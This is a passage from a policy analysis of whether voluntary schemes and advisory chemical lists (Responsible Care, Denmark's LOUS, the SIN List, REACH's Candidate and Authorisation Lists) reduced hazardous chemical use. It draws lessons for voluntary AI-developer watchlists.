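In the last row of the table, the developer keeps the capability because its rivals' restraint has already removed the threat of a law. This is free riding, or benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, and it arises when lawmakers judge an industry as a whole.

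Dawson and Segerson illustrate it with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms don't meet that target voluntarily. If both firms join the voluntary effort, each cuts to 8 units. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 units to meet the target. The table lists firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

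| | B joins | B does not join |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| A does not join | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Firm A does better by staying out if it expects B to join (a payoff of 100 instead of 96), and by joining if it expects B to stay out (84 instead of 64). So in the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts and the other makes none. The industry still meets the target and avoids the tax, but the cuts cost more in total than if the firms had shared them. With a stricter target of 12 units, there is also a stable outcome in which neither firm joins.

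Dawson and Segerson conclude that a voluntary agreement to reduce pollution can survive free riding, but this depends on one factory being able to make up for another by cutting twice as much. AI developers can't compensate in this way for a competitor that keeps a dangerous capability. Several developers might drop the capability and accept the loss, while anyone who wanted it went to the one that had kept it.

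### Joining for cover

A firm can also join a voluntary scheme and do little. King and Lenox distinguish adverse selection, in which poor performers join to disguise their record, from moral hazard, in which members adopt a standard on paper but avoid the work it requires. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, the scheme becomes what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", which protects the worst members along with the best.

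Firms that already perform well also have a reason to join. Brouhle and colleagues note that firms may set goals they would have met anyway and collect the public recognition. A long list of participants is therefore weak evidence that a scheme has changed anyone's behaviour. To find out whether it has, researchers need to compare members with similar firms that did not join.

King and Lenox made this comparison for Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association began in October 1989. The industry's reputation was poor, especially after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful firm suffered from other firms' accidents.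 Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

The association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Members chose their own targets, whereas the EPA's 33/50 Program specified the percentage by which participants should cut their emissions. Members also assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

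King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

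They found that members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than was typical for their line of business. This is only weak evidence that firms joined for cover, because the association made the programme a condition of membership. The members of 1990 therefore included firms that had joined the association earlier for other reasons, such as lobbying. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, though the difference was smaller.

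Members also improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved significantly more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year at the firm level. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to remove fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

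The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent over the decade, but the acceleration after 1990 came mainly from firms outside the programme. In the simpler firm-level model, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms that had not joined, which would have protected members and put pressure on non-members.

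The study's models explain little of the variation between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The study covers only toxic emissions, but the codes also dealt with matters such as accidents and transport, where members may have done better. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for firms' choosing to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) surveyed the debate and put both studies at the critical extreme, where voluntary programmes are considered counterproductive.

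King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and it could report a bad operator to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also need impartial checks.

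Another weakness was that the programme was meant to protect the chemical companies' shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI developers could respond to a watchlist in the same way, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because American law made factories report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

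The chemical industry eventually tightened Responsible Care. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In 2005, the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

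## Did companies drop chemicals named on purely advisory lists?

An advisory list should be easier to judge than a broad programme such as Responsible Care, because it names particular chemicals and researchers can check whether companies later use less of them. In Denmark, use of some chemicals fell after the government listed them, and some companies barred listed chemicals from their products. It is unclear how much the listing contributed, because there was no control group and other pressures were acting on the same chemicals. The evidence that companies consult the SIN List is stronger than the evidence that they drop chemicals because of it.

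### Denmark's List of Undesirable Substances

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (Danish EPA) published its first List of Undesirable Substances, or LOUS, in 1998 and revised it in 2000, 2004 and 2009. The preface to the Danish EPA's *List of Undesirable Substances 2004* (2004) calls it a "signal list". The agency wanted manufacturers, product developers and purchasers to reduce or stop their use of the chemicals in the long term, and left them to find replacements. The Danish EPA's *List of undesirable substances 2000* (2000) describes bans as one of many tools, along with voluntary agreements, labels, subsidies and purchasing guidelines.

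The Danish EPA's *List of Undesirable Substances 2009* (2011) explains how the agency chose the entries for the last edition. The agency first selected chemicals by hazard, taking those that the EU had classified as causing serious long-term harm, those that persist and accumulate, and suspected hormone disruptors. It also ran computer models on about 49,000 organic substances to predict which were dangerous, and estimated that these predictions were around 80 per cent accurate. These steps produced a "List of Effects" with some 19,500 substances.

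The agency then looked these substances up in the Danish Product Register, to which companies must report the hazardous chemicals they use commercially. It kept those used in quantities above 100 tonnes a year. It left out pesticides, motor fuels and substances used only in closed production systems, and added a few substances of special concern in Denmark, such as bisphenol A, regardless of quantity. The 2009 list had 40 entries, some of them groups of chemicals, down from 68 on the Danish EPA's 2004 list.

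The quantity rule distinguishes LOUS from the SIN List, on which a chemical can stay even if hardly anyone uses it. The agency still described its method as a hazard assessment, with tonnage as a rough guide to exposure. A company replacing a listed chemical could also use the longer List of Effects to check whether the replacement had similar hazards, even if nobody in Denmark was using it yet.

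LOUS had no legal force, but regulation was always a prospect. In 2004, the Danish EPA changed the list's selection criteria to follow the EU's planned authorisation system. In 2009, it told companies that wanted to be "a step ahead" that they could use LOUS while the EU was still compiling the Candidate List. A Danish company that dropped a listed chemical may therefore have been preparing for regulation.

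### Why chemicals left the Danish list

The Danish EPA's *Substances that have been removed from the LOUS* gives reasons for all 32 removals between the 2000 and 2004 editions, and most of them have nothing to do with companies using less, so the number of removals doesn't measure the list's success. Some removals do reflect lower use, because under the quantity rule a chemical that companies abandon eventually drops off the list. Antimony trioxide, for example, was removed in 2004 "because of reduced consumption".

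| Main reason for removal in 2004 | Entries |
|---|---|
| No longer met the agency's revised hazard criteria | 16 |
| Reduced or very low consumption | 8 |
| Carcinogenic form not in use in Denmark | 3 |
| New legal restriction or ban | 2 |
| New information about use indicated no risk | 2 |
| Unsuitable for computer assessment | 1 |

Only eight entries, a quarter of the removals, left the list because consumption had fallen or was very low. The agency does not say how far consumption had fallen or why. Three of the eight, including musk xylenes, had already been a high priority for special initiatives, and one of those three also faced a proposed EU ban, so the list was not the only pressure even in these cases. Removal was not always permanent. Phenol left the list in 2004 because it did not meet the new criteria, and returned in 2009.

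The removals of 2009 are harder still to interpret, because the agency replaced several tonnage limits with a single one of 100 tonnes. The agency's memo on the consultation, *Høringssvar på udkast til opdatering af "Listen over uønskede stoffer"* (Miljøstyrelsen, 2010), records the objections. Three environmental and consumer organisations counted 32 substances removed because the limit had gone up and another 21 removed only because the criteria had changed. They thought this sent the wrong signal to citizens and companies. The agency replied that it wanted to concentrate on the hazardous chemicals used in the largest quantities. A chemical could therefore leave LOUS without any company having used less of it, so the fall from 68 entries to 40 does not measure substitution.

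### Did the Danish list cause the reductions?

In the same memo, Miljøstyrelsen wrote that consumption of some substances had fallen and that the list had contributed to this. It also said that several companies had used LOUS directly to require that their products contain none of the listed substances. This is the best evidence that companies acted on the list, although the agency did not name them or say what they had stopped using.

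Its most specific examples were trichloroethylene, potassium dichromate and acrylamide, of which Danish companies now used only 10, 58 and 0.5 tonnes a year, respectively. All three had come off LOUS because consumption was falling, and the agency took that decline as a sign that the list had probably had an effect. The Danish Working Environment Authority was more tentative. It wanted epoxy compounds back on the list because there was now very little of them on the Danish market, "possibly" as a result of the 2004 edition.

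If use of a chemical falls after it is listed, the list may be the cause, but companies may also be responding to something else. Christensen, Schwöppe and Dyekjær (2019), in *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP*, found that registered volumes of chemicals now on the EU's Authorisation List had fallen considerably in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. They attributed this to regulation in general, could not separate the effects of the individual legal steps, and did not test for an effect of the dates when Denmark added the chemicals to LOUS. Companies in the other three countries had no particular reason to follow a Danish list, so the fall in all four countries suggests that much of the Danish reduction might have happened without LOUS. The comparison is rough because all four countries have a long history of replacing hazardous chemicals and the study did not compare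 listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones.

Danish consumption is also an incomplete measure because the Product Register covers chemicals and mixtures but not finished articles. Dansk Industri, the country's main industry federation, complained that LOUS ignored consumers' exposure through imported goods, and the agency agreed. If a manufacturer moved production abroad and shipped the treated product back to Denmark, registered consumption would fall while consumers remained exposed to the chemical.

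How the agency chose chemicals for the list can also make it look less effective than it was. A chemical normally stays on LOUS only while companies use a lot of it, so each edition consists largely of chemicals they have not given up. Miljøstyrelsen's *Uønsket kemi og bæredygtigt byggeri* (2016) reports that many listed substances were still in use in buildings, including lead, cadmium, formaldehyde, isocyanates and chlorinated paraffins. The list had not ended these uses 18 years after its first edition, but companies might have used even more of these substances without it.

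A fair test would follow all chemicals that were ever on the list, including those removed, and compare them with equally hazardous chemicals that were never listed. Substances just below the 100-tonne limit would be a natural control group, because they were on the List of Effects for the same hazards but the agency sent no signal about most of them. If use of chemicals just above the limit later fell faster than use of those just below it, that would be good evidence that listing mattered. There appears to be no published study of this kind.

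The OECD's *Chemicals management*, a chapter of its review of Denmark, reports that the first external evaluation of the government's chemicals action plans came only in 2017 and produced data that nobody had gathered systematically for earlier plans. The evaluators estimated that the benefits of the 2014–17 plan over 50 years would be between EUR 27 million and EUR 1.2 billion, and would exceed its costs. Because this estimate is a forecast for a plan with 14 separate actions, it provides little evidence of how companies responded to LOUS.

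### What held companies back

Trade associations' comments to the agency in the 2009 consultation help explain why a company might ignore an advisory list. The paint and varnish makers' association said that its members were increasingly international and could follow national advisory lists only to a small extent. The construction industry objected to the entry for borax and boric acid, which companies use to treat wood. It argued that Danish firms would face unequal competition, particularly in relation to Germany, unless the whole EU phased them out at the same time.

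Dansk Industri argued that companies work on replacements for years, so a list that changes with each edition can undermine a project already under way. The agency answered that an annex to the list named the chemicals it had removed since the previous edition, and that those removed because of falling consumption were still undesirable and worth replacing.

Several associations also complained that people had misused the list to brand products as dangerous and to demand immediate bans on legal chemicals. These complaints suggest that the list had some influence on customers or campaigners. However, the agency had sent its draft to about 234 organisations, and only 12 of the 33 that replied had any comments.

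The agency did not think publicity was enough. The environmental and consumer groups asked it to print the date each chemical was first listed, to put more pressure on companies. The agency refused because it did not believe this would speed up substitution. It said that price, the availability of substitutes and product development were also decisive.

Between 2012 and 2015, the agency reviewed every entry on LOUS, with a budget of about EUR 6.4 million according to the OECD. By February 2015, it had written strategies for 29 of the 40 entries. Miljøstyrelsen's *Notat om status for og resultater af arbejdet med kortlægning* (2015) lists the follow-up:

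| Type of follow-up | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Contributions to EU regulation | 30 |
| Research | 22 |
| Subsidies and partnerships with companies | 5 |
| National regulation | 3 |
| Enforcement | 3 |
| Information campaigns | 2 |

Nearly half of the initiatives were contributions to EU rules, and very few gave companies direct help with replacing a chemical. One subsidy paid for work on alternatives to nonylphenol ethoxylates, a group of surfactants, in primers and specialist paints, where replacements had been hard to find. The agency also offered grants, two years in a row, for packaging that would reduce the need for preservatives such as parabens. It received no applications, even though it had asked the cosmetics trade association to tell its members about the money.

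The agency never updated the 2009 list. The OECD says this was because the list's criteria largely overlapped with those the EU uses for substances of very high concern. Danish trade associations had already called LOUS superfluous for that reason, and the agency had replied that it might become so once REACH was fully in force.

### The SIN List as a forecast

ChemSec uses the same REACH criteria as the authorities but does not have to wait for a legal procedure to finish. *A Journey from SIN to WIN* (Ligthart, 2025), a presentation by a ChemSec staff member, describes the process. Toxicologists, hormone specialists and experts on how chemicals behave in the environment assess a substance using official guidance. Independent reviewers give a second opinion, and ChemSec makes the final decision. It can therefore list substances well before the authorities do, and in early 2013 the SIN List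 had 626 entries while the Candidate List had 138.

ChemSec presents this lead as the main attraction for business. ChemSec's *The SIN Producers List for Investors* (2013) calls the list "a peek into the future" of European regulation. If a company believes the forecast, it can redesign a product once, at a time of its choosing, instead of rushing when a legal deadline arrives. In terms of the economic models, ChemSec tells companies which chemicals a law is likely to cover, though it may not make that law more likely.

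This is also the best answer to Cefic's objection that the list had no legal value. Cefic was right, but a list that isn't binding can still be useful as a forecast.

ChemSec later used evidence to answer part of Cefic's other complaint, that the list included chemicals used only as intermediates. ChemSec had at first left out many oil distillates because it estimated that the vast majority were used only as intermediates. In February 2013 it added a large number of them, because companies' REACH filings showed that many had full registrations and so were not just intermediates. ChemSec also cited ECHA's statement that about half of all substances registered as intermediates were incorrectly registered. This evidence supports ChemSec's decision on the distillates, but it doesn't show whether Cefic was right about benzene and styrene, the two chemicals it had named.

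It is unclear how well the SIN List predicts regulation. One of Ligthart's slides names some early entries, such as the plasticiser DEHP and the persistent chemical PFOA, and adds "94% accuracy!" without explaining what was counted. ECHA's 2017 review counted the SIN List substances that were regulated or on their way to being regulated, but it doesn't show how many of them ChemSec had named first. Even a perfect forecast would show only that ChemSec can predict what regulators will do. To find out whether companies acted early, one would need to know how much of each chemical they used between ChemSec's listing and the official one.

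### Who uses the SIN List, and what for?

Ligthart attributes the list's success to a clear strategy, scientific credibility, good timing in relation to policy, alliances, and simple communication with some humour. This is the publisher's view of its own work. His figures are for website use, with 13,000 registered users and 135,000 visits in the previous year, mainly from the chemical industry and the companies that buy from it.

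These numbers are high for a technical database, which makes it hard to believe that industry ignores the list. But they don't measure how many chemicals companies dropped because of it. A visitor might be a buyer screening a new product, a consultant writing a report, or a producer checking whether its own chemicals are listed. ChemSec also points to a 2012 report for the European Commission that identified the list as a key driver of innovation in the EU chemical industry. That is closer to evidence that the list changed what companies did, although a company can develop a safer product and keep selling the old one.

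ChemSec has also tried to put pressure on producers. ECHA used to withhold the names of the companies that registered each chemical, but began to release them in late 2012, after ChemSec and the environmental law organisation ClientEarth took it to court. In March 2013, ChemSec added the producers and importers of SIN List chemicals to its public database, as *REACH reveals the companies behind the SIN List chemicals* (2013) reported. It also published a guide for investors that month. Of the 27 European chemical companies on a major stock index, 21 had registered at least one SIN List chemical.

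According to the guide, BASF had registered 45 SIN List chemicals, 18 of which were also on the Candidate List. Dow had registered 32, with 6 on the Candidate List, and Shell 99, with 4. Oil companies' totals are so high largely because of distillates that ChemSec had just added. The counts cover only production and imports in the EU, and each chemical counts once, regardless of how much of it a company sells. A company's total can also rise simply because ChemSec adds entries. Investors can use the counts to see who sells listed chemicals, but the counts are a poor measure of whether a company is moving away from them. Tracking that would require measuring the same set of chemicals repeatedly, preferably by weight.

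It is also unclear how much a poor score costs a company. The guide's examples of financial risk include convictions over asbestos, a fine of EUR 472 million for a toxic waste spill in Hungary, and Mattel's recall of toys containing lead. Sony lost about $150 million when illegally high levels of cadmium held up shipments of its PlayStation. These losses followed from accidents, lawsuits and unsafe or illegal products, and none came from investors punishing a company merely because an advisory list named one of its chemicals.

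### When a large customer adopts the list

A list with no legal force can still be compulsory for a supplier if an important customer insists on it. The Danish companies that barred LOUS substances from their products used the list this way. Greenpeace's Detox campaign, which targets 11 groups of chemicals in clothing production, works the same way. Brands have to pass the demand on to the factories that dye and finish their cloth. The textile industry's ZDHC programme has a shared list of chemicals restricted in manufacturing, and Walmart has a list of priority chemicals for the products it sells.

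The supplier's decision is then much simpler than after a government signal. It may lose the order if it does nothing, so it doesn't have to guess whether a law will follow. It also has less reason to fear being undercut, because other suppliers to the same customer face the same demand. But if the supplier gives up the chemical, the contract is the immediate cause. The list determined which chemicals the customer asked about, and might have achieved little if the customer had not adopted it.

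These reductions need careful measurement. A retailer can measure how much of a chemical is in the products it sells, but it cannot see whether a supplier still sells the old formula to other shops. If the whole market is moving away from a chemical, the retailer's figures will fall even if its policy has no effect. A convincing study would compare its suppliers with similar companies that do not sell to it. A brand can at least check compliance by sending a shirt to a laboratory.

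Companies tend to cite the law as their reason for replacing a chemical. ECHA reports that they named restrictions, the Candidate List and the Authorisation List as the most significant triggers. They saw little financial incentive and no competitive advantage in switching, and most of the difficulties they described were technical. Some market-leading multinationals were exceptions, having switched early mainly because of their own sustainability commitments.

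## Did lists work better with a disclosure duty or the prospect of a ban?

The best evidence suggests that companies cut their use of listed chemicals further when listing brought the prospect of a ban. In Sweden, volumes of chemicals that moved from the Candidate List to the Authorisation List fell by an estimated 41 per cent relative to those that stayed on the Candidate List. There is less evidence that the Candidate List's disclosure duty was enough by itself to reduce use. That evidence is one fairly convincing result for a single chemical, and surveys in which many companies said they began looking for replacements when a chemical was listed.

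### From the Candidate List to a permit

A chemical gets onto the Candidate List after a member state, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, proposes it as a substance of very high concern. Anyone then has 45 days to comment. Once the chemical is on the list, companies that sell it must give their customers a safety data sheet, and companies that sell articles containing it must tell consumers who ask. ECHA must be notified about such articles only if they contain more than one tonne of the substance a year in total.

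Every two years, ECHA recommends some of these chemicals for the Authorisation List. After another consultation, the Commission decides whether to add them. It sets the sunset date and an earlier deadline for permit applications, and it may exempt some uses.

ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) puts the average cost of applying for a permit at €200,000 for each use of a chemical, based on a survey of applicants. In September 2021, the Authorisation List had 54 entries, and nobody had applied for a permit for almost half of the chemicals on it. Companies may have replaced these chemicals, never used them, or used them only in ways that were exempt.

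The Candidate List is more than advisory. A company can't be sure whether the Commission will move a chemical to the Authorisation List, or how long a permit would last. *Impacts of the REACH candidate list of substances subject to authorisation* (Grunwald and Hennig, 2014) points out that this uncertainty can make companies less willing to invest in products that depend on the chemical, even though using it is still legal.

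### What the permit requirement added in Sweden

European consumption of chromium compounds fell steeply after the EU added several of them to the Candidate List in late 2010, but the listing may not have caused all of the decline. Europe was also recovering from a recession, and factories use fewer chemicals when they produce less. Measuring the listing's effect requires an estimate of how much companies would have used without it.

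ECHA did this with the synthetic control method. A researcher takes several chemicals that the authorities did not list and mixes their figures, giving each chemical a weight, until the mixture follows the listed chemical closely in the years before listing. The mixture's later path is the estimate of what would have happened anyway. In this example with invented figures, in tonnes, X is the listed chemical:

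| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After X is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical X | 100 | 90 | 80 | 42 |
| Chemical Y | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Chemical Z | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Mixture: two-thirds Y, one-third Z | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Use of X fell from 80 tonnes to 42, but the mixture of Y and Z suggests that it would have fallen to 70 anyway. Listing therefore reduced use by 40 per cent, from 70 tonnes to 42. Neither Y nor Z alone would have been a good comparison, because companies used more of Y than of X, and less of Z.

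ECHA applied a more elaborate version of this method to 97 chemicals, using data from 1992 to 2016 in the Swedish Products Register. Companies report their volumes to the register every year. All 97 chemicals were on the SIN List, and by 2016 all were also on the Candidate List. The Commission had moved 36 of them to the Authorisation List, and ECHA used the other 61 for comparison.

Volumes of the 36 chemicals fell by an average of 41 per cent relative to the comparison. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 64 per cent, so the data are compatible with a very small or a very large effect. ECHA calls this a strong finding and describes it as a cut of about 40 per cent five years after a chemical joins the Authorisation List.

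ECHA also checked whether the two groups had already been diverging before the Commission acted, and found no sign of it. It then repeated the calculation as if each chemical had joined the Authorisation List three years earlier. If the method were picking up an older trend, this false date would also have produced an effect, but it did not.

The checks make it less likely that the 36 chemicals were declining faster anyway. They can't rule out that something else affected those chemicals at about the same time, such as a new workplace rule. The Commission also didn't choose the 36 at random, and they may have been easier to replace than the rest.

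The 41 per cent is an average of the proportional change in each chemical, so one that companies use by the kilogram counts as much as one they use by the thousand tonnes. It therefore doesn't mean the total weight of these chemicals fell by 41 per cent. It also covers only chemicals in Sweden and, like the Danish figures, leaves out imported goods, as ECHA acknowledges.

The study can't measure the SIN List's effect, because every chemical in the study was on that list. If the SIN List had persuaded companies to halve their use of all 97 chemicals, use would have fallen by half in both groups, and the difference between their declines would have been zero. The same is largely true of the Candidate List, since the comparison chemicals joined it too. The study measures the extra effect of moving a chemical to the list that requires a permit.

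The figure could be too low or too high even as a measure of that extra effect. Companies may have given up some of the 61 comparison chemicals because they expected those to need permits too, in which case the permit system's total effect was more than 41 per cent. But if companies replaced chemicals on the Authorisation List with ones only on the Candidate List, volumes of the comparison chemicals would have risen, and the estimate would be too high.

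EU-wide figures support the same conclusion as the Swedish ones, though they have no control group. The European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010 2021* estimates that use of substances of very high concern fell by 4 per cent a year from 2010, or by 14 per cent a year after accounting for the date from which companies needed a permit. Use of five phthalates, which soften plastics in products such as flooring and shoes, fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2021, but use of anthracene oil and coal tar pitch fell by only 30 per cent.

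### Did the Candidate List have an effect of its own?

ECHA's second study comes closer to answering this, because it compared chemicals on the Candidate List with chemicals that were not on it. It used a European register in which about 30,000 industrial facilities report what they release, and covered releases into water and waste water from 2007 to 2017. Only three chemicals or groups of chemicals on the list had enough data, and 14 other pollutants were available for comparison.

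| Chemical or group | Estimated change in releases after candidate listing | Did the result hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,2-dichloroethane, a solvent | Down about 66 per cent, 2011–2017 | Yes, it passed ECHA's checks |
| Nonylphenols and their ethoxylates | Down about 74 per cent, 2015–2017 | No, the fall began two years late and failed a check |
| Octylphenols and their ethoxylates | No reliable estimate | No, the mixture did not match earlier releases |

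For 1,2-dichloroethane, the mixture closely matched the earlier releases. The chemical's releases then dropped while the mixture's stayed level. ECHA thinks it plausible that companies used less of the chemical because of the Candidate List and the prospect of a permit requirement. The study can't separate these two motives, so even this result doesn't show what a disclosure duty would achieve if no permit requirement could follow.

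There are other reasons for caution. The releases began to diverge from the mixture in the year before listing, so companies might have anticipated the listing, or something else might have been responsible. ECHA describes some of the reporting as erratic, and ECHA did not account for the effects of other laws. The mixture is also odd, because 38 per cent of it is fluoranthene and benzo(g,h,i)perylene, which are mainly by-products of burning and which companies don't choose to use as they would a solvent. A factory can also release less of a chemical by treating its waste water better, without replacing the chemical.

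Christensen and colleagues saw no clear effect on 1,2-dichloroethane in the product registers of the four Nordic countries. This does not contradict ECHA, because there was little use left to reduce. Danish companies reported no use of the chemical, and Swedish companies had stopped using large amounts of it by about 1999.

Their study started with all 43 entries on the Authorisation List in November 2018. They left out 13 at the start for lack of usable data and five more later on. For each remaining chemical, they plotted the reported volumes and marked three dates: when authorities first officially recognised the hazard, when the chemical joined the Candidate List, and when it joined the Authorisation List. Then they judged by eye which date the decline seemed to follow.

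Much of the decline had happened before the Candidate List existed. For example, annual use of trichloroethylene, a metal-cleaning solvent, fell between 2000 and 2016 from 736 tonnes to 10 in Denmark and from 504 tonnes to 7 in Sweden. The biggest drop came just after the EU classified it as a carcinogen in 2001, nine years before it joined the Candidate List. The 15 chemicals that the EU had classified as dangerous to health in the 1990s were also mostly in low use before they joined the list.

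For other chemicals, the later legal steps seem to have mattered more. Use of chromium trioxide, a chemical used in chrome plating, fell mostly towards the end of the period. Christensen and colleagues found 14 chemicals whose use seemed to respond to the Candidate List or the Authorisation List in at least one country. But the study could not rank the legal steps, because the dates were often too close together to tell which list was responsible and companies were sometimes reacting to several measures at once.

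ECHA could isolate the effect of one of the steps because it had a control group. Every chemical in the Nordic study ended up on the Authorisation List, so there were none that stopped at an earlier stage to compare them with.

Christensen and colleagues summarise a 2017 Austrian study that was less favourable to the Candidate List. For a small selection of chemicals, it found no visible effect on Nordic volumes when they became candidates, except for four lead compounds. *Advancing REACH* (Bunke, Löw and colleagues, 2021), a review of 15 studies and reports on REACH and substitution for the German Environment Agency, concluded that authorisations and restrictions had led companies to replace more hazardous chemicals, but only in combination with other laws. It also found that the amount of substitution was hard to measure because data on production and trade were too imprecise.

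### When companies say they started

Companies' own accounts make the Candidate List look more important than the volume data do. ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020) reports a survey sent to 554 companies and industry associations affected by REACH, to which 96 companies replied. The survey asked companies that had replaced a chemical because of the authorisation process at which stage they had started the replacement. A 2017 survey by the consultancy EFTEC for the European Commission asked 56 respondents which stage gave them the most important legal incentive.

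| Stage | ECHA: when substitution started | EFTEC: most important incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities examine the chemical | 10% | 9% |
| It joins the Candidate List | 25% | 43% |
| ECHA recommends it for the Authorisation List | 21% | 27% |
| It joins the Authorisation List | 27% | 7% |
| Companies apply for permits | 17% | 11% |
| After the permit decision | Not asked | 3% |

In 56 per cent of the answers to ECHA's survey, companies said they began to act before the chemical joined the Authorisation List. Companies facing a restriction also moved early. In a third of their answers, they said they began when authorities announced plans to propose it, and in only 30 per cent did they say they began at the final decision. This supports the economic models in which a firm acts because it expects a law.

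These surveys seem to conflict with the Swedish data, in which volumes of the 36 chemicals did not drop relative to the comparison chemicals before the 36 went on the Authorisation List. One likely explanation is that companies kept using the old chemicals while they found and tested replacements and changed their products, which can take years. Another is that the comparison chemicals were also on the Candidate List, so companies had the same early reason to replace them.

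The surveys also have weaknesses. The ECHA percentages in the table come from 36 companies that gave 48 answers in total, so one answer is worth about two percentage points. ECHA mostly approached companies that had applied for permits or used the chemicals concerned, so they don't represent European industry as a whole. A company that had quietly replaced a chemical years earlier would have had no reason to apply for a permit and might never have received the survey.

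In ECHA's survey, restrictions made up 19 per cent of the reasons for substitution, the authorisation process 15 per cent, and customer demand and companies' own sustainability policies 13 per cent each. But these reasons overlap. Some companies told ECHA that their sustainability policy was partly to move away from chemicals on the Candidate List, and others mentioned customers' lists of banned substances. An official list can therefore influence companies even when they don't give regulation as the reason.

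### How a listing damages reputations

Grunwald and Hennig tried to explain why customers react to a chemical that is still legal. In their model, a listing makes buyers more aware of the danger and more inclined to blame the supplier for it. They blame the supplier more if safer alternatives are available, because the supplier could have switched. Buyers then think worse of the supplier and order less, and the drop in orders passes up the supply chain to the chemical's manufacturer.

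A listing can instead temporarily raise demand for a chemical. Buyers who depend on the chemical and have no alternative may take the listing as a warning that it will soon be scarce, and stock up. Grunwald and Hennig compare this to people who hoarded traditional light bulbs before the EU phased them out.

They tested these ideas against the German answers to a survey that the European Commission commissioned in 2011. The answers came from 181 chemical manufacturers, 161 companies that used chemicals and 9 distributors. Only 18 per cent of the manufacturers made a chemical on the Candidate List. Of those that described the effects of a listing, 55 per cent said that it had reduced demand at least sometimes. Among companies that used listed chemicals, 61 per cent said that a listing had at least sometimes led them to choose a less hazardous replacement, and 80 per cent reported higher costs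 from having to inform customers.

Distributors reacted most strongly, with 57 per cent asking suppliers to stop delivering products that contained a listed chemical or to guarantee that their products contained none. But the survey included only nine distributors.

Manufacturers seem to have been less worried about their reputation than this suggests. Twenty-three per cent had withdrawn a chemical from the market because of REACH, but only 22 per cent gave the Candidate List as the reason for a withdrawal. Others cited a restriction or the cost of registration. When a critical chemical became unavailable, 77 per cent of the users who answered had switched to a less hazardous one at least sometimes, and 39 per cent had found another supplier in the EU. So when a few manufacturers stop selling a chemical, they can cause many of their customers to replace it.

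The survey has no control group and doesn't measure how much demand fell. It also dates from 2011, when companies had only a few years' experience of REACH. But it does show how a duty to disclose can work without a ban. When a company has to tell a customer that its product contains a listed chemical, the customer has a reason to ask for another product. None of the AI lists creates a duty to disclose.

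### Which chemicals regulators choose to list

A list that may lead to a ban gives companies a reason to keep their products off it. In February 2020, 144 of the 303 individual substances on the Candidate List were neither produced in nor imported into the European Economic Area. Some had gone out of use before the listing, and others had never been on the European market. On the Authorisation List, 36 of 86 substances had never had a registered producer or importer.

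Among substances registered under REACH, those that cause cancer, alter DNA or damage reproduction were much more likely to be on the Candidate List. But the number of European countries that produced or imported a substance was a stronger predictor than hazard. With hazard, volume and the amount of published research held constant, the odds of listing would be about 520 times lower for a substance produced or imported in every country than for one produced or imported in none. Hardly any substance is at either extreme, so the figure is more useful as a measure of the pattern's strength than as a prediction. The Candidate List also tended to contain substances with lower volumes than those on the SIN List, which has no legal consequences.

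This pattern doesn't prove that companies lobbied successfully. Governments may have started with substances that nobody would defend. They may also have listed some unused substances to stop companies from adopting them later as replacements, which would be a sensible use of the list. Germany and Sweden proposed many of the unused substances, and both have long supported strict rules.

A count of listed chemicals exaggerates the lists' effect, because listing a chemical that nobody in Europe uses can prevent future use but can't reduce present use. This doesn't weaken the 41 per cent estimate, since the Swedish study covered chemicals that companies had reported using, but the estimate applies to fewer chemicals than the Authorisation List contains.

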